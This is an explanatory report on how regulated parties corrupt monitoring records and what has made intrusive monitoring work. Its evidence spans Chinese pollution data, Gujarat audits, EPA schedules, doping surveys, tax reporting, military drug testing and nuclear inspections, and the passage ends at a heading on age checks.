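In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a number, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and to distort the activity it measures, an idea now called Campbell's law. When nothing depends on a reading, errors fall on both sides of the true value and nobody gains from them. Once a high reading brings a fine, whoever takes the reading or pays for it gains only from errors that make it too low.

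China's rating of its cities gave local officials a reason to falsify pollution readings. Between 2006 and 2010, the central government gave 113 cities up to 20 points a year for air quality, based on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was below 100. A city got no points if less than 30% of its days qualified and all 20 if more than 85% did, and between those thresholds each extra blue-sky day added about 0.1 points. Recording a reading of 101 as 99 therefore added as many points as cleaning up the air on a day when the index would have been 300. Local officials' chances of promotion depended partly on such targets.

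Records can mislead in four ways. Someone may enter a false number, or an auditor may do so to keep a client. The number may be accurate but come from a day when the monitored party behaved better than usual. There may also be no number for the days that matter most.

### False readings in China

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for altered readings in the 113 cities' daily data from 2001 to 2010. They had no independent measurements, so they examined how the readings were distributed. A city can't control its air precisely, so days just under the blue-sky limit should be about as common as days just over it. If officials slightly lower readings that are just over the limit, there will be too many days just under it and too few just over it.

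About half the cities had a sharp jump of this kind in their readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across. Readings of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined whether a day qualified, had no such jump. Genuine measures such as driving bans could produce a cluster of days below the limit, but not a sudden break at the limit. Ghanem and Zhang also compared similar cities on days with the same weather. Suspicious readings were most common when the wind was low and visibility was good. Pollution builds up in still air, and residents who can see clearly have little reason to doubt a good reading.

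They called this evidence suggestive because it relies on assumptions about how honest readings would look. The test could also miss cheating, because a city that cut every reading by 20% would show no jump at the limit.

China then changed who handled the data. In 2012, the environment ministry announced a system of automatic monitors that send readings directly to the central government and the public. Cities switched on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after each switch. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have worsened that much on the day each city switched. If the automatic readings were accurate, the earlier ones had understated pollution by about 26%. Some of that gap may be honest error, since the old equipment may have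 been less accurate.

Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that the false readings had led residents to protect themselves too little.

Automatic transmission protects a reading only after the instrument has taken it. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that in late 2016 the authorities arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotaging air-quality detectors, including by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. The yarn changed the air that reached the sensor, so nobody had to alter the data afterward. China's top court and prosecutors made tampering a criminal offense in December 2016. The article also describes a new cottage industry of consultants who specialized in falsifying emissions data.

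Companies' own monitors raise the same problem. Sensors in the smokestacks of Chinese coal power plants continuously measure sulfur dioxide. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with satellite data after a tougher standard took effect in July 2014. The smokestack readings fell by 13.9%, but the satellite measure fell only about half as much.

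Satellites also pick up sulfur dioxide from other sources, so the smaller fall in their readings does not prove that plants cheated. But Karplus and colleagues found that satellite and plant readings agreed less where the standard had tightened more, which is more suspicious because plants there had more to gain from a false reading.

### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

A regulator that distrusts firms' own figures can require an outside audit, but this helps only if the auditor has no reason to please the firm. The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator.

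The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's license for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half by lottery for two years of reformed audits. The reform had four parts:

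- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

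Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced re-checks at plants still under the old system. The table compares their readings with the auditors' for eight pollutants.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of violations missing from the auditors' reports | 65% | 14% |

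Auditors under the old system tended to report readings just under the limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while re-checks found 19% in that range. A reading slightly under the limit keeps the client out of trouble and attracts less attention than an implausibly clean one. Making up a reading also costs less than taking a real measurement.

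Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reform, so the change in reporting cannot be explained only by the reform bringing in more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

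The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why the rise was so small. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor, and they were the ones that cut their pollution.

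The trial tested the four parts as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report falsely. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business.

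About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, with or without the reform, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been less likely to file. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors had it run longer. Still, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

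Accurate readings can still mislead if the monitored party knows when they will be taken. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particle pollution, and counties that exceed them face expensive restrictions on industry. Many monitoring sites measure particles only one day in six, because daily measurement costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for the one-in-six schedule. The EPA publishes each year's schedule in advance.

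Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution around air monitors that ran only one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit and was almost zero when its air had recently been good.

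Weather and ordinary business activity are unlikely to follow a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap at sites that measured pollution every day, and the gap disappeared when a site's monitor was retired. This is strong evidence that someone responded to the schedule, even though the average effect is small.

Local governments may have coordinated some of the response. They issue public warnings that ask people to pollute less on high-pollution days, and across 346 cities and metropolitan areas these warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days. Factories may also have shifted production to unmonitored days. The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days tended to be larger in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can presumably shift production more easily.

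A 7% gap between monitored and unmonitored days could decide whether a county met the limit for average fine particle pollution, which was 15 micrograms per cubic meter. Suppose a county's usual level is 16 and it cuts pollution by 7% only on monitored days. Its official average is 14.9, which complies, but its true average is 15.8. Actual pollution falls by only 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter, compared with 1.1 in the official record.

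People can prepare for any check if they know its date. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could run their filters just for that day. Alleged smugglers of AI chips have set out dummy servers for inspectors.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed two of three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. A nearby air monitor on a firehouse roof in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a cover-up.

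*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined whether pollution monitors miss more readings when high pollution is expected. State agencies run most of these monitors, and many of these agencies also forecast air quality, so they know when to expect high pollution. The EPA generally allows a monitor to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and ignores the missing days when it calculates whether a county complies. Jersey City issued 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. The firehouse monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings, but that share fell by 28 percentage points on alert days.

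The researchers then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country. With that many tests, some monitors would look suspicious by chance, so they compared each result with what randomly chosen alert dates would produce. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that already exceeded a federal limit were more likely to have such gaps than other monitors in the same state.

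EPA officials said that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. This innocent explanation could account for some of the gaps, but it doesn't make the remaining data more representative. Mu and colleagues estimated that fine particles at the suspicious monitors exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter on 23% of the days with missing data. At other monitors, pollution was about the same on days with missing data as on recorded days.

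Nurses' "exempt days" in Rajasthan removed absences from the record without anyone having to falsely mark a nurse present.

### Drug tests and anonymous surveys in sport

Athletes' use of banned drugs is harder to check because satellites can't measure it. About 1% of drug tests in sport are positive each year. Many substances leave the body quickly, so tests can detect them only for a short time after use.

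Researchers have tried to measure doping with surveys that protect athletes who confess. In 2011, a team led by Rolf Ulrich surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete answered either a question about doping or a harmless one, depending on a private random step such as thinking of a birthday. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and could not tell which question the athlete had answered.

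The researchers could still estimate the overall rate. Suppose 800 of 1,200 athletes are randomly assigned the doping question, and the other 400 get a harmless question that half of people would answer yes to. The harmless question should produce about 200 yeses. If there are 550 in total, about 350 came from the doping question, so about 44% of the 800 admitted doping.

An estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the drug tests at those events were positive, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

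The survey estimates may be much too high. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey at the same events, which gave athletes one statement about doping and four about birthdays and asked only how many of the five were true. Each birthday statement had even odds of being true, so those four would average 2, and an overall average of 2.21 would imply that about 21% had doped. This method gave 21.2% at the World Championships, where the same athletes took both surveys in random order, and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. James and colleagues found a similar gap in another sample, where the first method gave 55.4% and the second 12.8%.

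Athletes who misunderstand the instructions or answer carelessly can distort either survey. Random answers pull the estimate toward 50%. If a third of athletes answered at random and 10% of the rest had doped, the first survey would give about 23%. But random answers alone can't push an estimate above 50%, so they don't explain the 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. Either more than half the athletes there had doped, or some said yes for another reason, such as confusion about which question to answer.

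The lower estimates have problems too. Petróczi and colleagues calculated that 32% of respondents to the second survey at the World Championships did not follow the instructions. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues re-analyzed both sets of results in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (2023) and criticized the second method.

*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used surveys of this general kind. It estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year (margin of error 8.9% to 21.1%). In the studies that checked, an average of 28.8% of respondents had not followed the instructions.

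A low rate of positive tests is poor evidence that a sport is clean. If 14.1% of athletes dope each year and testing catches about 1% of all athletes, each doper has roughly a 7% chance of being caught. This estimate is crude because the surveys include less prominent athletes than officials usually test, and some positive tests come from accidental use. But even at the low end of the margin of error for doping, the chance would be only about 11%. By Becker's formula, a 7% chance of a penalty deters an athlete only if the penalty is more than 14 times the gain.

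### Making records harder to corrupt

The most promising remedies take control of the record away from the people who are judged by it. Gujarat's reform changed who chose and paid the auditor, and it has the strongest evidence because it was tested in a randomized trial. In China, monitors began sending data automatically to the central government, so the data no longer passed through local officials.

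Companies under pressure to look good may still manipulate other records. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, a 2025 paper, linked China's automatic monitoring system to manipulation of company earnings. If the system caused that manipulation, it made pollution data more reliable but company accounts less so.

A second independent source can expose false entries even if the regulator uses it only occasionally. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified the reports for all 15, and each had a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check would be about 96%. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks made auditors more careful elsewhere. Under the old system, where audit firms had not expected re-checks, those that had recently had one reported more accurately at other plants.

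The second source can also be a foreign government or a satellite. Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under Report Air Pollution in China* describes an analysis that found significant differences between local stations and monitors at US embassies and consulates in five large cities. Satellites cover far more places but measure less precisely. The one Zou used passed over at about 10:30 a.m. and gave one value for the column of air above each 10-kilometer square.

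Daily measurement removes the incentive to clean up only on certain days. Zou estimated that measuring only every sixth day saves about $12 million a year, compared with $48 million spent on the whole particle monitoring network. Measuring on random days would be another solution, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random days are harder to administer.

Regulators can fill gaps in monitoring data with estimates instead of ignoring them. Mu and colleagues could estimate 39% of missing fine-particle readings from monitors within 20 miles, and all of them with a model that uses satellite data. Zou told the podcast Resources Radio that when too much data is missing, the US Acid Rain Program, which limits power plants' emissions, fills the gap with the highest recent reading, and that very little data goes missing as a result.

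This rule works because a plant usually loses by switching off its monitor. It would work less well for city air. An agency that expects the worst day of the year would still gain by missing it, since the gap would be filled with the highest recent reading, which would be lower than the true one. The regulator could fix this by filling gaps on alert days with a much higher value.

### What a falling violation rate means

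A falling violation rate can mean fewer violations or better hiding, as with the count of hake vendors caught. A rising rate can be just as misleading. In Gujarat, auditors reported violations in 15.5% of readings under the old system and 33.1% under the reformed one. A regulator with only these reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse, although the plants under the reformed system had become cleaner.

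Regulators can look for warning signs in the records themselves, such as a cluster of readings just under the limit, gaps on days when regulators expect high pollution, or better results on days when checks are scheduled. But a careful cheat can avoid leaving these signs, so their absence doesn't prove that the records can be trusted.

Independent measurements give stronger evidence of whether pollution fell. If smokestack readings fall by 14% and satellite readings by 7%, the regulator has good evidence that pollution fell by about 7% and weaker evidence that it fell further. The Gujarat trial provides this kind of evidence for Alm and Shimshack's view that enforcement deters polluters, because its pollution measurements came from neither the plants nor their usual auditors.

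A regulator can estimate how many violations go unreported by re-checking a small random sample of reports. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports and 100 of them show a violation. It re-checks 90 of the other 900 at random and finds violations in 27, or 30%. About 270 of the 900 are therefore probably false, and the true number of violations is about 370.

The next year, 50 reports show a violation. The regulator re-checks 95 of the other 950 and finds hidden violations in 19, or 20%, which implies about 190 among all 950 and a true total of about 240. Actual violations therefore fell by about a third, while recorded violations fell by half. With samples this small, each estimate could be off by about 80 violations in either direction, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain.

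## Where has intrusive monitoring worked, and why?

Denmark's tax agency has also re-checked a random sample of reports, on a much larger scale. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the agency thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The audits showed that people hardly ever evade tax on income that somebody else has already reported.

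### Income that employers and banks report

The audits found an evasion rate of 0.23% on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, and around 40% on self-employment income, which taxpayers report themselves. The tax agency later sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves of the sample. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income that third parties reported, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

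When a third party reports income to the tax authority, a computer can compare the report with the taxpayer's return without an auditor. This raises the probability of detecting underreported income close to 100% at little cost. An employer also has little reason to help a worker lie, because it deducts wages from its own taxable profit and would pay more tax if it understated them.

The agency randomized the audits but not the reporting, so the 0.23% and 40% figures cover different kinds of income. Self-employed people have more cash customers and more expenses to exaggerate, which may explain part of the gap. Auditors also miss income that leaves no trace, such as wages paid in cash. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on employers and employees who evade tax together, and those employers do have a stake in the breach. As in Ecuador,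 taxpayers can still misreport whatever the third party doesn't know.

### Treaties that moved money between tax havens

Until recently, banks in tax havens did not report to their customers' home countries. In August 2009, France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information on request. Over the following months, someone recorded one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France.

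The French-Swiss treaty was one of more than 300 that tax havens signed between April and the end of 2009. The G20 group of large economies had threatened sanctions against any haven with fewer than 12 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested the treaties with confidential data on bank deposits in 13 havens. After a haven signed a treaty with a country, deposits there by that country's residents fell by about 11%. But deposits rose in havens that had no treaty with the country, and two years into the crackdown, total deposits across all havens were the same as before.

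Under the treaties for exchanging tax information, a tax office could ask only about a named person whom it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different one of those clients, the requests would have covered less than 5% of them.

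The network also had large gaps. Linking all 52 havens to every other country would have taken about 11,000 treaties, but havens signed or amended only 861 between 2004 and mid-2011. Nearly a third of the treaties from 2009 were between two havens, which helped a haven reach its quota of 12 treaties without exposing its customers to the countries where most of them lived.

The deposit data include companies' money, so tax evaders may have reacted more strongly than the 11% suggests. That would not change the finding that the money stayed in havens.

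### Automatic reports from more than 100 countries

In 2017 and 2018, more than 100 countries and territories, including all the large offshore financial centers, began automatically exchanging bank information under the Common Reporting Standard. Banks must identify account owners who live abroad and report each account's balance and income every year. The bank's government sends the reports to the owner's home country, which no longer has to suspect someone before it can get their account information.

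*Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, an OECD analysis, found that automatic exchange of information was associated with a 22% fall in foreigners' deposits in these centers, compared with about 10% for exchange on request. But a fall in deposits doesn't show whether the owners now pay tax. Boas and colleagues could check this directly because Denmark let them match about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year to the whole population's tax records and international bank transfers.

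Researchers estimated that without the new system, Danish households would have hidden about 30 billion kroner in 2019 in accounts held in their own names. The table shows what happened to that money.

| Outcome | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 44% |
| Owners kept it abroad but began to declare the income | 20% |
| Tax agency can now see it, though most owners still don't declare it | 12% |
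| Still out of reach | 24% |

Most of the money that returned from abroad belonged to the richest 0.1% of households. Their declared wealth rose by the same amount when it arrived, which suggests they had been hiding the money.

Boas and colleagues estimate that the offshore tax gap fell by about 70%, with a range of 56% to 95%. The estimate depends heavily on the 30 billion kroner, which nobody can observe, though they reached a similar figure of about 27 billion separately, using global investment statistics. Leaks from offshore firms in the same years may also have frightened some people into bringing money home, in which case the reporting system caused somewhat less of the fall.

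The response was also large in Switzerland. Baselgia's *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* finds that the prospect of automatic exchange led 107,000 taxpayers to disclose 42.3 billion francs under an amnesty, more than 6% of GDP.

### What remains hidden offshore

Third-party reporting works less well across borders. Danes failed to declare at least 16% of the dividends and interest that foreign banks reported in 2019, compared with 0.23% of the income that third parties reported in the earlier experiment. Many taxpayers may not yet have known about the new system, so the 16% rate could fall.

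The foreign reports also contain many mistakes. In a random audit experiment, about 80% of people who reported moderately less than their bank did had really underreported, compared with only about 45% of the 100 people with the largest gaps. Many of the other gaps arose because banks reported the wrong amount or currency, or because taxpayers entered the income in the wrong box. The agency therefore can't correct tax returns by computer, as it can with wages.

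Some reports never arrive. Boas and colleagues identified 20,383 Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign account in two consecutive years, and who therefore clearly had an account to report. The agency could match only 48% of them to a foreign bank's report. Part of the shortfall arises because it can match only 68% of all the reports it receives to a person. Allowing for that, foreign banks seem to have sent no report for

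(68 − 48) / 68 ≈ 30%

of these people, who held an estimated 17% of the group's foreign wealth. The most careful evaders may avoid bank transfers that the agency can see, so the true share for all evaders could be higher.

Danish officials can't audit a bank in Singapore, and officials in Singapore gain no tax revenue by auditing it for them. The bank may not want to lose customers by reporting their accounts. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) describes a bank on the Isle of Man whose records leaked. The rules made other firms, such as investment funds and trust companies, responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there. The customers control some of these firms, so they are in effect reporting on themselves.

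Researchers disagree about how much shell companies hide. Boas and colleagues found no evidence that much Danish wealth held through companies remains out of reach, although they had less data on this wealth. Parrinello reports that Denmark and Britain could trace the owners of only 60% of the passive companies in the reports, which are companies that mainly hold investments.

Worldwide, tax havens report about 40% less wealth than they are estimated to hold, according to Parrinello. The share of offshore wealth that escapes tax could be higher or lower, because some people declare accounts that no bank reported and others don't declare accounts that a bank did report.

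Some money has also moved to places the system doesn't cover. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate. *Tackling tax evasion* found that households shifted deposits to havens that had not yet joined, although the shift did not appear in a larger set of countries with less detailed data.

Coverage also varies widely by region. In *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, Godar and Vergara (2026) estimate that close to 100% of the offshore wealth owned by Europeans and North Americans is potentially covered, but that 37% of the offshore wealth owned by sub-Saharan Africans and 48% of that owned by people in the Middle East and North Africa is not. The United States has its own system and gives other countries less information than it receives. For Latin Americans, 76% of offshore wealth appears to be covered, but only 44% is if accounts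 in the United States are secret in practice.

Godar and Vergara also report that offshore wealth has stayed at about 7% of the world's household financial wealth since 2001. Automatic exchange could have reduced evasion without changing this share, because a Dane who leaves money in Switzerland and starts paying tax on it still holds offshore wealth.

### Random drug tests in the US military

Since 1981, the US military has routinely given its members random urine tests for drugs and generally dismissed those who fail, although at first some branches gave junior members a second chance. The share of personnel who said they had used illegal drugs in the past month fell from 27.6% in 1980 to 8.9% in 1985 and 3.4% in 1992.

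Civilian drug use also fell in those years, so testing can't account for the whole decline. Mehay and Pacula (1999) found in *The Effectiveness of Workplace Drug Prevention Policies* that military personnel used drugs significantly less than civilians after the program began but not before, and concluded that the program had a sizeable deterrent effect.

A comparison like this can mislead because drug users may avoid joining a military that tests for drugs. To allow for this, Mehay and Pacula also used a survey that followed the same people over time, comparing those who stayed in the military with those who stayed civilians. Soldiers may also have been less willing than civilians to admit drug use. Officers, who have the most to lose, reported very low rates, but excluding them barely changed the gap.

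Drinking trends provide another check on whether testing reduced drug use, because alcohol was legal and the drug tests did not target it. *Trends in alcohol, illicit drug, and cigarette use among U.S. Military personnel* (1995) found that drug use fell steadily from 1980 to 1992, while most of the apparent fall in heavy drinking came from changes in the makeup of the force. A general turn toward healthier living would probably have reduced both.

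The chance of catching an occasional user was low. Navy and Marine commanders had to test 10–20% of their personnel each month. If a sailor used a drug once a month and it stayed detectable for three days, a test on a random day would have about a 10% chance of finding it. Even at the higher testing rate, the sailor would have a 2% chance of being caught each month and would go about four years on average before being caught. Mehay and Pacula cite estimates of between one and ten years for users who make no effort to avoid the tests, and longer for those who use drugs just after a test. By Becker's formula, a 2% chance deters only if the penalty is more than 50 times the gain. For a sailor who uses drugs once a month, losing a career could well be that large a penalty.

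More recent figures are less reliable. In a 2015 survey, 0.7% of active-duty personnel reported using illegal drugs in the past year and 4.1% reported misusing prescription drugs (Congressional Research Service, 2018). But only 8.6% of those invited gave usable answers (Navy Times, 2018), and people who use drugs may have been less likely to respond.

### Short jail stays for drinkers and probationers

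South Dakota has tried the opposite combination, a very high chance of a small penalty. Its 24/7 Sobriety program, which began in 2005, orders people whose offenses involve alcohol, such as repeat drunk drivers, to stop drinking. Most take a breath test every morning and evening, and some wear an ankle bracelet that detects alcohol through the skin. Anyone who fails or misses a test usually goes straight to jail for a day or two.

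Participants passed about 99% of their breath tests. This overstates how many stayed sober, because the body can clear several drinks in the 12 hours between tests. Arrests are a more independent measure. Beau Kilmer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared counties that adopted the program at different times. They estimated in 2013 that it cut arrests for repeat drunk driving by 12% and for domestic violence by 9%. The evidence on traffic crashes was mixed. Counties chose when to join, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but the countywide effect is impressive for a program that covered only some of the drinkers.

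Hawaii's HOPE program applied the same idea to people on probation for drug and other crimes. A judge warned them that they would go to jail for a few days, starting at once, each time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the program in a randomized trial with about 500 probationers in Honolulu. After a year, 21% of those in HOPE had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13% of its drug tests, and the others failed 46%.

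Trials on the mainland did not reproduce the result. A larger randomized trial of more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas found no significant difference in new arrests, and a separate trial in Delaware also found no benefit. According to the four-state trial's evaluation, the sites had largely delivered the program as designed, so poor execution probably does not explain the finding.

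Part of the difference may come from ordinary probation in Honolulu, where officers had often let violations pile up before asking a court to act, so HOPE had a lot to improve on. The judge who created the program, Steven Alm, may also have been unusually persuasive. Neither trial can separate these explanations. In South Dakota the tests targeted drinking, which was the direct cause of the offenses, whereas a mainland probationer could pass every drug test and still commit a burglary.

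### Nuclear inspections

Inspectors have done best at checking weapons that both sides have declared. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Each country also kept inspectors for 13 years at the gate of a missile plant in the other country, where new missiles would have to pass.

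The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the warheads on long-range missiles. Each side told the other how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count them. They could do this only ten times a year, but random choice made it hard to cheat on a large scale. If one side had overloaded 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would have found at least one of them with a probability of

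1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%,

and two years of checks would have raised this to 88%.

These inspections depended on both governments wanting them to continue. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

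The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the harder job of checking that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors compare a country's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. This works well for material that a country has declared, but a government that wants a bomb can build a secret supply.

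In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium and found nothing missing, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment program, partly in other buildings at the same site. The world learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. In 1997, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places.

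Secret nuclear sites have continued to come to light by means other than inspection. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed another at Fordow in 2009. Syria never declared the building that Israel bombed in 2007, which the IAEA later concluded was very likely a reactor. Data center inspectors would face the same difficulty with a site nobody had told them about.

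IAEA inspectors caught North Korea's breach in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Very few countries have built nuclear weapons since inspections began, but most never seriously tried. Inspections probably reassured these countries about their neighbors. This reassurance may matter as much as catching cheats, but it's hard to measure.

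### Conditions for success

Six conditions recur in cases where intrusive monitoring worked and are often missing where it failed. The table gives the main case for each condition and the kind of evidence behind it.

| Condition | Main supporting case | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A chokepoint | Employers and banks in Denmark | Comparison of cases |
| An informant with no stake in the breach | Auditors in Gujarat | Randomized trial of a package of reforms |
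| Coverage of the main substitutes | Bank treaties, then automatic exchange | Changes over time in the same havens |
| Swift and certain sanctions | 24/7 Sobriety and HOPE | Trials with conflicting results |
| A sanctioning body that wants to act | Teachers and nurses in Rajasthan | Comparison of two trials |
| People who cannot easily leave | The US military | Comparison of cases |

Tax havens provide unusually good evidence for monitoring substitutes as well, because the same havens went through both partial and near-complete coverage. Money moved between havens when treaties covered only some of them, and much of it returned home once coverage was nearly complete. But automatic exchange also meant that tax authorities no longer needed prior suspicion to get information, so wider coverage can't explain all of the return.

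The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence on the role of informants than the Danish audits, because a lottery decided which plants got an auditor they did not pay. As informants, foreign banks fall somewhere between an employer and an auditor hired by the polluter, and evasion on the income they report also falls in between. Boas and colleagues found that banks reported more reliably in countries that already use bank data to fill in their own residents' tax returns, which suggests that reliable reporting depends on practice as well as motive.

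An enforcer willing to act may matter more than good information. Parrinello cites work by Alstadsæter and colleagues in which account holders moved up to 73% more money home from havens that enforced the reporting rules strictly, and did not respond at all where enforcement was weak. Countries that receive the information can also fail to enforce. Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026), in *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, find that declared foreign income in South Africa doubled to about $400 million a year after automatic exchange began, but banks were reporting about $800 million. Failing to declare foreign income raised a taxpayer's chance of an audit correction by only about 1 percentage point, from roughly 10%. The risk was much higher for the largest accounts, whose owners also declared more.

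Those results come from comparing havens or taxpayers that also differ in other ways. No trial has randomly assigned enforcers to be willing or reluctant.

The case for swift and certain sanctions is weaker than its popularity suggests. The camera program for teachers supports it, since pay depended automatically on attendance. But the mainland HOPE sites had less success, even though sanctions were prompt and probationers could not easily leave. The military deterred drug use even though its tests would have taken years to catch an occasional user, probably because the penalty was so large. Certainty may be necessary mainly when penalties are small.

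The idea that monitoring works better on people who can't leave rests on the loosest comparison. Soldiers can't resign at will, and someone on 24/7 Sobriety who walks away faces arrest. By contrast, officials in Karnataka feared that doctors would quit if they enforced attendance, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But soldiers and probationers differ from doctors and governments in many other ways, including how much power their monitors have over them.

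The conditions also tend to occur together, making it hard to tell which matter most. Danish wage reporting meets nearly all of them, so its success can't show what would happen if one were missing. Monitoring of offshore banking is more informative because it meets some only partly. Its informants have mixed motives, and evaders still have some substitutes. Even in Denmark, a capable tax agency receives the reports but can't reach about a quarter of the money.

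## How well do age checks and blocks on websites hold?

Danes who want to hide wages have to find an employer who will pay them in cash, but a teenager who loses a TikTok account can open another within minutes or watch the same videos without one. Online services also tend to be responsible for monitoring their own users, and they lose users whenever they enforce the restrictions.

An age check is a know-your-customer check limited to whether someone is old enough. A service can accept the age a user states, estimate it from a face scan or account behavior, or ask for an ID or bank record. Stricter checks are more intrusive for everyone who uses the service, including adults whom the rule does not restrict.

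### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

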